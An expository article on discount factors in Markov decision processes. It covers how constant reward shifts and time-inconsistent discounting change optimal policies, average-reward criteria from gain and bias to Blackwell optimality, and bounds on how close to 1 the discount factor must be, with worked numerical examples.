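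In an episodic task, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on the episode's length T. A positive c therefore favours long episodes, and a negative c short ones. Suppose an agent can finish on the first step with a reward of 5 or on the fifth with a reward of 10. With γ at 0.9, the values are 5 and 6.56, so the agent should wait. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward to encourage speed, the values become 4 and 2.47, and the agent should finish on the first step. The subtraction raises the γ above which waiting is optimal from about 0.84 to about 0.96.

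Adding 2 to every reward creates a different problem. The slow exit is now worth about 14.8, but if the agent can stay in the task forever, staying is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the optimal policy is never to finish.

An episode that ends is equivalent to one that enters a final state and earns 0 forever. When the designer adds a constant c to the rewards, the ranking of policies changes because the reward in the final state stays 0. If that reward also increased by c, every policy's return would increase by c/(1 − γ), as in a continuing task, and the ranking would stay the same.

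### Why the discount factor is normally constant

All these comparisons assume that each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ. Suppose instead that a reward t steps away has the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t), and that an agent must choose between a reward of 10 after 1 step and a reward of 15 after 3 steps. The values are 10/2 = 5 and 15/4 = 3.75, so the agent prefers the 10. If both rewards are 10 steps further away, the values become 10/12 = 0.83 and 15/14 = 1.07, and the agent prefers the 15.

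An agent that starts far away will therefore plan to wait for the reward of 15. Its preference weakens as it gets closer. The options tie when the smaller reward is 3 steps away, and after that the agent abandons its plan and takes the 10, even though the world hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing new. With geometric weights, the agent's preference depends only on whether 15γ² exceeds 10, so it is the same at every distance.

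People show a similar pattern. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

An agent is time-consistent if it never has a reason to abandon a plan that was optimal when made, unless it learns something new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) worked out what this requires of a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, can revise the plan at any date, and weights future enjoyment by how far away it is. The consumer keeps to the original plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as those dates approach. For example, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1956 as they do in 1957. This holds for every pair of dates only if the weight falls by a constant proportion per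 unit of time, which gives it the form k^t, where t is the delay. Strotz called this "the harmony case".

He did not claim that people discount this way, and he said that anyone who thought it realistic would need to explain why. The geometric form is older than his result. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), the economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937 because it was easy to work with, and described his assumptions as arbitrary. Consistency is a good reason to use it in an artificial agent, but that reason came later.

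Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose weights can change with age. At each age, such an agent has a list of weights for all future dates. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the list at each age is, over the remaining dates, a constant multiple of the original list.

One direction of the proof follows directly, because multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. For the other direction, suppose the relative weight of two dates changes between one age and another. Then an environment can offer the agent a choice between a reward at the first date and a reward at the second, with sizes chosen so that the agent prefers one reward when it is at the earlier age and the other when it is at the later age.

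If the weights also depend only on the delay, this condition gives Strotz's answer, that each weight must be a fixed fraction of the one before. This follows because the weights seen one step later must be both a shifted copy of the original list and a multiple of it.

A wider range of weights is time-consistent if the weights are tied to particular dates. For example, a workshop owner who counts every week in full until a known closing date is time-consistent, because the owner stops repairing worn machines near the end but planned to do so from the start. An owner who discounts each winter week by a factor of 0.9 and each summer week by a factor of 0.99 is also time-consistent, because the relative weights of any two dates stay the same as the owner ages. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses a discount function under which an agent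 becomes more far-sighted as it ages and still keeps to its plans. Weights of 1/t², with t counted from the agent's first step, have this property. Waiting from step 1 to step 2 reduces a reward's weight by 75%, while waiting from step 100 to step 101 reduces it by only about 2%.

Changing γ as the agent ages does not work, because the agent may not follow its earlier plans. Suppose that in the two-choice MDP, where the optimal choice switches at γ = 0.84, the agent uses a γ of 0.9 for all future rewards today but will use 0.8 for all future rewards from tomorrow. Today it plans to go right whenever it returns to state 0, but when it returns, it will go left because 0.8 is below the switching point.

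The harm from inconsistency depends on how much the weights change. In the extreme case, an agent with a moving window can put off a reward for ever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the reward for stopping is 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. An agent with a two-step window never stops. An agent with γ = 0.9 values stopping on the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it stops on the third.

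Small inconsistencies do much less harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured with the agent's original weights, is limited by the sum of the changes in its weights from one age to the next. Rounding errors in the powers of γ therefore have little effect, as does ignoring rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, if that number is large enough.

The usual Bellman equation also depends on consistency, because it only works if tomorrow's agent ranks the future the same way today's agent does. With hyperbolic weights the rankings can differ, so one set of values can't represent both.

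An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for this. Strotz describes two strategies: preventing or penalising the change in advance, or choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter formalise the second by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In their example, an agent can take 4 now, or take 1 now and choose again on the next step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. Its current weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking 4 now is worth 8 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9. But on the second step its weights will be 3 for that step and 1 for the next, so it will take the 3 immediately. Under its current weights, the resulting sequence of 1 and 3 is worth only 5, so the agent should take the 4 now.

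Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a policy from which no single player wants to deviate. But there may be several such policies with different values, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent should follow. They see this as another reason to choose time-consistent weights.

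## What does an agent optimise when future rewards are not discounted?

Setting γ to 1 gives every step the same weight, but in a task that never ends, the total reward can then be infinite, which makes it useless for ranking policies. In 1960, Ronald Howard instead compared policies by their average reward per step. Later theorists added finer criteria because an average over an endless future does not reflect what happens at the start.

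### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step:

g = limit, as T grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]/T

If the workshop owner never repairs the machine, it eventually wears out and then earns 4 a week, so the gain is 4. If the owner always repairs it, a good machine lasts four weeks on average and a repair takes one. The machine is therefore good in four weeks out of five, and the gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

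Each of these gains is the same whether the machine is good or worn today, although a good machine is clearly the better start. The bias measures this difference. It is the expected total by which a policy's rewards from a given start exceed or fall short of its gain:

h(s) = (E[r₀] − g) + (E[r₁] − g) + (E[r₂] − g) + …

If the machine is never repaired, a worn machine earns the gain of 4 every week, so its bias is 0. A good machine earns 6 more than the gain each week for an average of four weeks, so its bias is 24. If the machine is always repaired when worn, the biases are 1.92 for a good machine and −7.68 for a worn one, so starting with a good machine is worth 9.6 more over the whole future.

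We can find these numbers without adding up an endless series, from a version of the Bellman equation with no discount factor:

g + h(s) = expected reward now + expected bias of the next state

*Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) explains that this system has one more unknown than equations. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the equations true, so they determine only the differences between biases. To match the definition, the bias must also average zero in the long run. In the workshop, 0.8 × 1.92 + 0.2 × (−7.68) = 0.

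For some policies, the running total of the differences between each reward and the gain never converges. If the rewards alternate between 2 and 0, starting with 2, the gain is 1 and the running total alternates between 1 and 0. The bias is therefore defined as the long-run average of the running totals, which is 0.5 in this case.

### Discounted value when gamma is close to 1

Both quantities also appear in the ordinary discounted value. Suppose the expected reward at step t is g + d_t, where d_t is the deviation from the gain. Then

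V(s) = Σ γ^t × (g + d_t) = g/(1 − γ) + Σ γ^t × d_t

As γ approaches 1, the last sum approaches the plain sum of the deviations, which is the bias. This gives the expansion

V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1

For a worn machine that the owner always repairs, the first two terms are already accurate at moderate values of γ:

| Gamma | g/(1 − γ) | g/(1 − γ) + bias | Exact value |
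|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38 | 30.32 | 30.00 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 68.32 | 68.16 |
| 0.99 | 760 | 752.32 | 752.30 |

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves a related bound. At every γ, the discounted value differs from g/(1 − γ) by at most the span of the bias, which is the bias's largest value minus its smallest. In the workshop the span is 9.6, and at γ = 0.8 the actual differences are 8 for a worn machine and 2 for a good one.

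The proof first bounds the undiscounted total reward. By the equation for the bias, the expected total over T steps equals T × g, plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the state reached after T steps, so it differs from T × g by at most the span of the bias. The gap between the discounted value and g/(1 − γ) is a weighted average of these differences over all T, with weights that add up to 1, so it can't exceed the span either.

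The vanishing terms involve increasing powers of the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ, each multiplied by a constant called a higher-order bias. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define each higher-order bias as the bias of the process in which every state's reward is replaced by the negative of that state's previous bias. If two policies have the same gain and the same ordinary bias, the first higher-order bias is larger for the policy whose extra reward comes sooner.

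### A bonus at the start, and a long wait

Suppose one policy earns 1 per step forever, and another does the same but also collects 100 on the first step. The bonus adds 100/T to the average over T steps, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, so both policies have a gain of 1. Their biases are 0 and 100, and the second policy's discounted value is higher by 100 at every γ. According to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), theorists introduced bias optimality to supplement the gain because policies with equal gains can collect different rewards before they settle into their long-run pattern.

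Bias does not help in a second example, where the gains differ. One policy earns 1 per step from now on. The other earns nothing for D steps and then 1.1 per step for ever. Waiting has the higher gain however large D is. The discounted values are 1/(1 − γ) for starting now and 1.1γ^D/(1 − γ) for waiting, so waiting is better only if γ^D is greater than 1/1.1, which means

γ > 1.1^(−1/D)

| Steps without reward (D) | Waiting is better when gamma exceeds | Steps before the plain totals are equal |
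|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9905 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.9981 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 11,000 |

If D is 50, an agent that runs for 500 steps collects a reward of 495 by waiting and 500 by starting at once, even though waiting is still the only gain-optimal choice.

The expansion shows why no finite wait can change this. The waiting policy's bias is −1.1 × 50 = −55, whatever the value of γ. Its advantage from the higher gain is 0.1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and passes 55 at a γ of about 0.998. A larger D raises this threshold, but the threshold always stays below 1.

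### A series of stricter criteria

The difference between two policies' values has an expansion of the same form. When γ is close enough to 1, the first nonzero term determines the sign of the difference, so we can compare policies one term at a time. A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any starting state. It is bias-optimal if it also has the highest bias among the gain-optimal policies. In the workshop, never repairing is not gain-optimal, so it is not bias-optimal either, even though its bias of 24 from the good state is far above 1.92.

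Arthur Veinott extended this into an endless series of criteria in 1969, now known as sensitive optimality. For each n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, a policy π* is optimal at level n if, against every other policy π and from every state,

limit, as γ approaches 1, of (V(π*) − V(π))/(1 − γ)^n ≥ 0

At n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. At n = 0, it leaves the difference in bias if the gains are equal. From n = 1 onwards, it divides by powers of 1 − γ, which is close to zero, so it magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish.

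For example, suppose one policy earns 2 now and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 now, 1 on the next step and nothing afterwards. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, which differ by 1 − γ, and this difference vanishes as γ approaches 1. Dividing the difference by 1 − γ gives 1, so only the first policy is optimal at level 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar three-state example, in which both total rewards are 2 and only level 1 separates the policies.

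Each level implies all the lower ones. Veinott showed that once n reaches the number of states, raising it further adds no new requirement. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a much smaller bound for problems with whole-number rewards. This bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of states and also depends on the size of the rewards. The analysis also covers games in which two players with opposite interests control different states.

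### Blackwell-optimal policies and why they exist

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. This is the strictest criterion, equivalent to being optimal at all of Veinott's levels. The idea comes from Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which treats the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones.

In a finite MDP, at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The best policy can't keep changing as γ rises towards 1, because it can switch at only finitely many values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the rest of the proof, which uses the largest γ below 1 at which the values of two policies cross from some starting state. At any γ above this, a single policy is optimal from every starting state, and it stays optimal as γ rises towards 1 because no other policy can overtake it.

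In the workshop example, the last crossing is at a discount factor of 4/7. Always repairing is optimal above that point, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy. In the waiting example with D at 50, the last crossing is at about 0.998, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to wait.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also gain-optimal. If another policy had a higher gain from some state, the term g/(1 − γ) would give that policy a higher discounted value there once γ was close enough to 1. A gain-optimal policy may not be Blackwell-optimal, though, because the policy without the bonus of 100 is gain-optimal but is not optimal at any γ.

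### Risk-averse agents

The proof needs a finite list of policies to compare, which a risk-averse agent may not have. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) considers an agent that values an uncertain total S at (1/θ) × ln E[e^(θS)]. The agent is risk-averse when θ is negative. With θ at −0.5, for instance, it values an equal chance of 0 or 10 at about 1.37, although the expectation is 5.

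Discounting makes the agent behave as if it were less averse to risk for later rewards, because a reward n steps away enters the exponent as θ × γ^n × reward. With γ at 0.99, the factor θ × γ^n for a reward 100 steps away is only 37% of its value for a reward now. The best plan may therefore be cautious at first and bolder later, even in the same state. There are infinitely many plans that can change with time, so there may be no value of γ above which one plan stays best.

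Pitera and Stettner describe a weaker property that still holds. For any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the optimal discounted plan applies at step n is also optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent applies it at every step. How close γ must be can depend on n. They credit the theorem to an earlier paper written with Nicole Bäuerle, *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024). In the later paper, they assume for simplicity that every state can follow every other in a single step, but note that much weaker conditions are enough.

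### Where the agent can end up

The gain depends on where a policy eventually takes the agent. A state is recurrent under a policy if the agent, once there, keeps coming back to it, and transient if the visits eventually stop. A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states in which the agent can get from any state to any other but can never leave the set.

An MDP is unichain if every policy has exactly one recurrent class. Under a given policy, the agent eventually enters the same class wherever it starts, though different policies may have different classes. The workshop is unichain. An owner who never repairs ends up with a worn machine for ever, and an owner who always repairs keeps moving between the two states. In a unichain MDP, a policy's gain does not depend on the starting state.

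An MDP is multichain if some policy has two or more recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the agent never leaves once it enters and keeps revisiting. The gain of such a policy can depend on where the agent starts, because the starting state affects which class it ends up in.

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Two towns joined by a two-way road are a simple example. This MDP is also multichain, because a policy of always staying put keeps the agent in whichever town it started in. The highest achievable gain is still the same from both towns, since the agent can always travel to the better one and loses only a finite amount of reward on the way. If the roads were one-way, a wrong turn could permanently lower the gain. Boone and Tuynman assume a communicating MDP so that a learning agent can explore without getting trapped.

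The two towns also show that a tiny change in policy can make the gain jump. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in the first town and nothing in the second. If it starts in the first town and always stays put, its gain is 1. If it instead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving to the other town at every step, it spends half its time in each town in the long run, and the gain falls to 0.5. The same happens for any nonzero chance of moving, however small, as long as it is equal in both towns. The discounted value changes smoothly with the chance of moving. At γ = 0.99, a 1 in 100,000 chance lowers it only from 100 to 99.9.

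Many learning algorithms improve a policy through small changes, and Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps can make these algorithms inefficient. A unichain MDP has no such jumps, but they note that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems, even if the transition probabilities are known. Solms mentions a weaker condition that is quick to check. It allows some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, and requires that the agent can travel between all the others. This ensures that the highest gain is the same from every starting state.

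In a recurrent MDP, every policy keeps returning to every state, so no policy has a start-up phase in states that it later abandons. Dewanto and Gallagher state that gain-optimal policies are always Blackwell-optimal in this case. That is true if only one policy has the highest gain, but it can fail when policies tie. Suppose state A offers two actions. The first earns 2 and leads to state B, while the second earns 1.5 and leads to B or back to A with equal probability. State B earns nothing and leads to A. Always choosing the first action and always choosing the second both give a gain of 1, but their biases from A are 1/2 and 1/3. The first policy also has the higher discounted value from A at every γ below 1, so the second is gain-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal. At γ = 0.9, the values are 10.53 and 10.34.

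### What each criterion is for

Discounting suits tasks with a real interest rate or a real chance of stopping, and it works for any chain structure. But many tasks do not supply a value for γ, and the choice can change what the agent does. In the waiting example with D at 50, the task description does not determine γ, yet the agent starts at once if the designer picks 0.99 and waits if the designer picks 0.999.

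Without discounting, an agent can maximise its average reward per time step. This suits a system that will run for much longer than any start-up phase, such as the queue that Solms studies, where a controller decides which arrivals to admit. The objection is that, under this criterion, a higher long-run average reward justifies any finite loss, and an agent with a limited life may never earn the loss back.

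Average reward also has a problem in episodic tasks. If an episode ends in a final state that earns 0 forever, every policy has a gain of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a step that returns the agent to the start, so that the task repeats forever. The gain can then differ between policies, but it measures reward per step instead of reward per episode. In the earlier example, the agent can finish on the first step with a reward of 5 or on the fifth with a reward of 10. Counting one step for the reset, the quick exit earns 2.5 per step and the slow exit about 1.67. The quick exit is therefore optimal, even though the slow exit earns twice as much per episode.

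Bias and the higher levels are used to choose only between policies with exactly the same gain, and are most useful when early rewards matter. If the policy without the bonus of 100 earned 1.0001 per step instead of 1, it would be the better policy under every criterion from gain to Blackwell optimality, even though it would need a million steps to make up the 100.

Exact ties in gain are hard to confirm from data. Boone and Tuynman describe an MDP with a single unknown reward, in which one policy is best if the reward is above a certain level and another is best otherwise. No finite amount of noisy data can prove that the reward is exactly at that level, where the gains tie. Their algorithm therefore treats nearly equal policies as tied and narrows the tolerance as data accumulate. For any chosen level of optimality, its probability of recommending a wrong policy falls to zero. But an algorithm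 can stop with a chosen level of confidence only if exactly one policy passes a test that compares the actions in each state first by gain and then by bias.

Blackwell optimality suits tasks that have no natural γ but where the start-up phase still matters. It applies to every chain structure. The main difficulty is computing a Blackwell-optimal policy. One direct method works through the levels in order and solves three linear programs at each, and another treats γ as an unknown throughout the calculation. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation of either method.

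Solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ above the last crossing is simpler, but Dewanto and Gallagher warn that setting γ extremely close to 1 creates a rounding problem. Suppose two policies earn 1 per step in the long run and their discounted values differ by 1 − γ. With γ at 1 − 10⁻⁹, the values are about a billion and differ by a billionth. Detecting that difference takes more than 18 significant digits, but standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16. γ therefore has to be above the last crossing without being too close to 1, and the definition of Blackwell optimality does not specify where that crossing is.

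## How close to 1 must the discount factor be to give the best long-run policy?

Finding the last switching point directly means comparing policies in pairs, and even a problem with ten states and two actions per state has 1,024 policies. Theorists have therefore looked for a γ that is high enough to give a Blackwell-optimal policy in every problem of a given size. That γ can be extremely close to 1, but a much lower one is often enough if the designer accepts a small loss in average reward.

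### One policy's threshold and the Blackwell discount factor

A Blackwell-optimal policy is, by definition, optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a solver using a γ above this threshold may still return a different policy that ties with it. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal.

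Their example has a single decision between three actions:

| Action | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then 0 forever | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8, then 0 forever | 6γ − 8γ² |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 forever | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The second action's value exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The third action's value is 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. So the first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 it ties with the third action, which a solver may return instead, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

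Between the two thresholds, a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal can be optimal only at isolated values of γ. The Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal throughout this range, so any other policy that is optimal at some γ must have the same value there. Unless two policies are equally good at every γ, they can tie at only finitely many values. A designer is unlikely to pick one of these values by chance, but a solver with limited precision can choose the wrong policy near one. At γ = 0.74, the third action is worth 0.9998, so an error of 0.0002 could make it look best.

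All three actions in this example have a gain of 0, because the rewards stop, so the third action is average-optimal, although Grand-Clément and Petrik say it is not. It is worse only in its total reward, which is 8/9 instead of 1. If the process returned to the start every three steps, the thresholds would be the same, and the third action would have a gain of 8/27 instead of 1/3.

### Why switching points cannot be too close to 1

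Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor that can be computed without solving the problem. They assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. The limit depends on m, on the number of states S, and on r∞, the largest absolute value among the rewards' numerators.

The argument uses the polynomial p of degree 2S − 1 that is zero wherever two policies have equal value. To see why 1 is always one of its roots, write each policy's value as n(γ)/d(γ), where d(γ) is the determinant of I − γP. Here P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. Then

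p(γ) = n₁(γ)d₂(γ) − n₂(γ)d₁(γ)

Each row of P sums to 1, so multiplying I − P by a column of ones gives zero. The determinant of I − P is therefore zero. Both terms of p contain such a determinant, so p(1) = 0.

Distinct roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients also can't be too close together. In the simplest case, the equation aγ = b, with whole numbers a and b and a larger than b, has the root b/a, which is at least 1/a below 1. A root very close to 1 therefore needs large coefficients. For p, multiplying by m^(2S) clears the fractions, and the sizes of the resulting coefficients add up to at most

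L = 2 × S × r∞ × m^(2S) × 4^S

A theorem that Siegfried Rump proved in 1979 then says that distinct roots of a polynomial of degree N are more than

1/(2 × N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N)

apart. Since 1 is a root, every switching point must be at least this far below 1.

If a problem has two states and rewards of −1/2, 0 and 1/2, with m = 2 and r∞ = 1, then N is 3, L is 1,024 and the distance from 1 is about 10⁻¹¹. The designer would need an effective horizon of about 100 billion steps to be certain of a Blackwell-optimal policy.

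Such a long horizon rules out value iteration, because the number of rounds it needs grows with 1/(1 − γ). Linear programming finds the optimal values from a system of inequalities, and its running time depends instead on the number of digits needed to write γ. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

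Any such limit must depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary. For instance, if an agent can either earn 1 per step immediately or earn nothing for one step and 1 + δ per step afterwards, waiting is better only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + δ). This threshold approaches 1 as δ shrinks, even though the number of states stays the same.

### Sharper bounds

In *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (June 2025), Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz improved the limit in two ways. They found tighter limits on the coefficients, and they replaced Rump's theorem, which separates every pair of roots, with a result by Lagrange that they used only to separate roots from 1.

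In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues narrowed the comparison to policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. With n states, this lowers the bound on the polynomials' degree from 2n − 1 to n − 1.

They also wrote the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to 0 when γ is close to 1. A bound by Cauchy then applies: if no coefficient is larger than H in size, any positive root is at least 1/(2H). For the workshop, the polynomial is 3 − 4ρ, whose root of 3/4 corresponds to γ = 4/7. In general, the interest rate at the Blackwell discount factor is at least

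1/(4 × W × M^(n−1) × C(n+1, k))

where W is the size of the largest reward after scaling to whole numbers, M is the common denominator of the probabilities, and k is (n+1)/2 rounded down. C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n+1.

The table shows the effective horizons that the three formulas guarantee to be long enough when rewards are −1, 0 or 1 and M is 2:

| States | Grand-Clément and Petrik | Gaubert and colleagues | Allamigeon and colleagues |
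|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹¹ | 768 | 25 |
| 10 | 3 × 10²⁶⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁰³⁶ | 2 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ |

All three are worst-case limits, so a large number in the table doesn't mean that a particular problem needs a long horizon. Subtracting 4 from the workshop's rewards of 10, 4 and −2 and then dividing by 6 turns them into 1, 0 and −1 without changing any policy's rank. When M is 4, the newest formula shows that any γ above 0.98 is high enough, while the true threshold is 0.57. The 2023 formula requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round such a value to exactly 1.

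The formulas also depend on every digit of the data, whether or not it is meaningful. If an engineer estimates each probability from 1,000 observations, M can be 1,000, and for ten states the factor M^(n−1) alone is 10²⁷. Most of the precision in those estimates is noise, because another 1,000 observations would give different fractions.

### Problems that need a very long horizon

Some problems have a Blackwell discount factor extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can either wait forever and earn nothing, or give up 1 unit of reward to start flipping a coin. After nine heads in a row it earns 1 per step forever, but any tail sends it back to the start, where it can give up another unit to try again.

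This game has ten states, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/512. An attempt is worth making when γ⁹/(512 × (1 − γ)) exceeds 1, which requires a γ above about 0.998, or an effective horizon of about 520 steps. Each additional head in the required run adds one state and roughly doubles this horizon. If each stage succeeded with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, the ten-state game would require a horizon of about a billion steps.

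In general, the horizon in this construction must exceed (2W − 1) × M^(n−1), where 2W − 1 is the reward given up by an attempt. The newest upper limit also contains the factor M^(n−1), which no future proof can remove because this construction requires it. The remaining gap between the two limits comes mainly from C(n+1, k). For ten states, M = 2 and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the horizon needed in the worst case is between 520 and about 950,000 steps.

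The construction relies on random transitions. If every transition is certain, M is 1 and the factor M^(n−1) disappears. Deterministic problems therefore have much lower limits, especially if the designer only wants the highest gain. In the table below, c is a positive constant that can differ between entries, and the exponential formulas for deterministic problems assume that the size of the rewards is fixed.

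| Effective horizon | Deterministic problems | Problems with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the highest gain | About 4W × C(n+1, 3), which grows like n³ | Must exceed M^(n−1) in the coin game |
| Enough for Blackwell optimality | e^(c√n log n) | About 4W × M^(n−1) × C(n+1, k) |
| Needed in the hardest known examples | e^(c(n log n)^(1/3)) | (2W − 1) × M^(n−1) |

In a deterministic problem with ten states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, an effective horizon of about 660 steps is enough to guarantee the highest gain. Blackwell optimality can require a horizon that grows faster than any power of the number of states, though more slowly than an exponential.

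The hard deterministic examples come from number theory. An agent can either stay put for zero reward or go round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial in the discount factor. The loop's value is positive exactly when the polynomial is positive, so the last discount factor at which the best policy changes is the polynomial's largest root below 1. Mathematicians have not settled how close to 1 such a root can be when all the coefficients are small whole numbers.

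The upper limit of e^(c√n log n) has two independent proofs. The first uses the fact that, in a deterministic problem, optimality at roughly √n of Veinott's levels is enough for Blackwell optimality. No similar reduction in levels is available when transitions are random. The second uses the Mahler measure, which describes the size of a polynomial through its roots. Gaubert and two colleagues introduced this method, but Allamigeon and colleagues, a group that includes all three, later found that it relied on a theorem with a missing condition. The corrected version still gives the limit for deterministic problems, but for problems with random transitions it always gives a weaker limit than the formula based on Cauchy's bound.

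### Accepting a small loss in gain

An agent can need a long horizon to find the exact best policy even when the choice hardly matters. If waiting one step raises the agent's reward from 1 to 1.000001 per step, the agent needs an effective horizon of about a million steps to prefer waiting. But the wrong choice lowers its long-run reward by only 0.000001 per step, so a designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.001 per step could use any γ in this example.

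For approximate optimality, the important quantity is H, the span of a gain-optimal policy's bias from its smallest value to its largest. Suppose that the highest achievable gain, g*, is the same from every state. A discounted-optimal policy then has a gain of at least

g* − (1 − γ) × H

A discount factor γ of at least 1 − ε/H, which gives an effective horizon of at least H/ε, is therefore enough to keep the loss below ε per step.

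The proof starts from Boone's bound on discounted values, which implies that the gain-optimal policy is worth at least g*/(1 − γ) − H from every state. The discounted-optimal policy is worth at least as much from every state, so any weighted average of its values also meets this bound. If each state is weighted by the share of time the discounted-optimal policy spends there in the long run, the expected reward at every future step equals that policy's gain, and the average value is the gain divided by 1 − γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ shows that the gain is at least g* − (1 − γ)H.

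In the workshop, H is 9.6, so a horizon of 96 weeks keeps the loss below 0.1 a week. If the designer also knows the gap between the best and second-best gains, they can find a γ that guarantees no loss at all. Never repairing earns 3.6 a week less than always repairing, so the software can't choose it once (1 − γ) × 9.6 is below 3.6, that is, when γ is above 0.625. This is much closer to the true threshold of 0.57 than the 0.98 derived from the size of the problem. Boone proves a limit that also depends on the smallest difference in gain, but Allamigeon and colleagues note that evaluating it requires computing gain-optimal policies first.

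Tolerance does not help in the coin game. The agent needs about 1,022 flips on average to get nine heads in a row and pays for about 512 attempts, so H is about 1,500. H roughly doubles with each additional state. An agent whose horizon is too short never plays, so its gain is 0 instead of 1.

The span can also be misleading if the highest gain depends on the state. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance at each step of falling into a pit, where it never gets a reward again. Until it falls, it can leave for a safe place and get 0.5 per step from the moment it leaves. Leaving is gain-optimal and its bias is 0 in every state, so the span is 0. Yet an agent with γ below about 0.999 stays, eventually falls into the pit, and has a gain of 0.

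Gaubert and colleagues credit the condition that γ be at least 1 − ε/H to *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022). The condition applies to weakly communicating MDPs, in which the agent can travel between all states except those that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Gaubert and colleagues call H the diameter, which normally means the longest expected travel time between two states by the fastest route, but the proof above needs only the span.

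### How many samples the reduction needs

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can also solve a discounted problem instead of the average-reward one. Theorists usually assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action, and they count how many samples the learner needs.

For discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, Wang, Wang and Yang cite a rate of about 1/((1 − γ)³ × e²) samples per state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors, where e is the acceptable error in the discounted value. No method can do much better in the worst case. To keep the loss in gain below ε, the learner can set 1 − γ to ε/(2H) and e to H. It then needs about H/ε³ samples per state and action, ignoring constants as well.

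Zurek and Chen (2023) reduced this to H/ε² in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*. They showed that weakly communicating problems with γ at or above 1 − 1/H need only about H/((1 − γ)² × e²) samples per state and action. With H at 10 and ε at 0.01, the rate falls from 10 million to 100,000. The worst-case rate for discounted problems still holds, because it covers problems whose span grows with the effective horizon. For average reward, the new rate is the best possible in H, ε and the numbers of states and actions, up to logarithmic factors.

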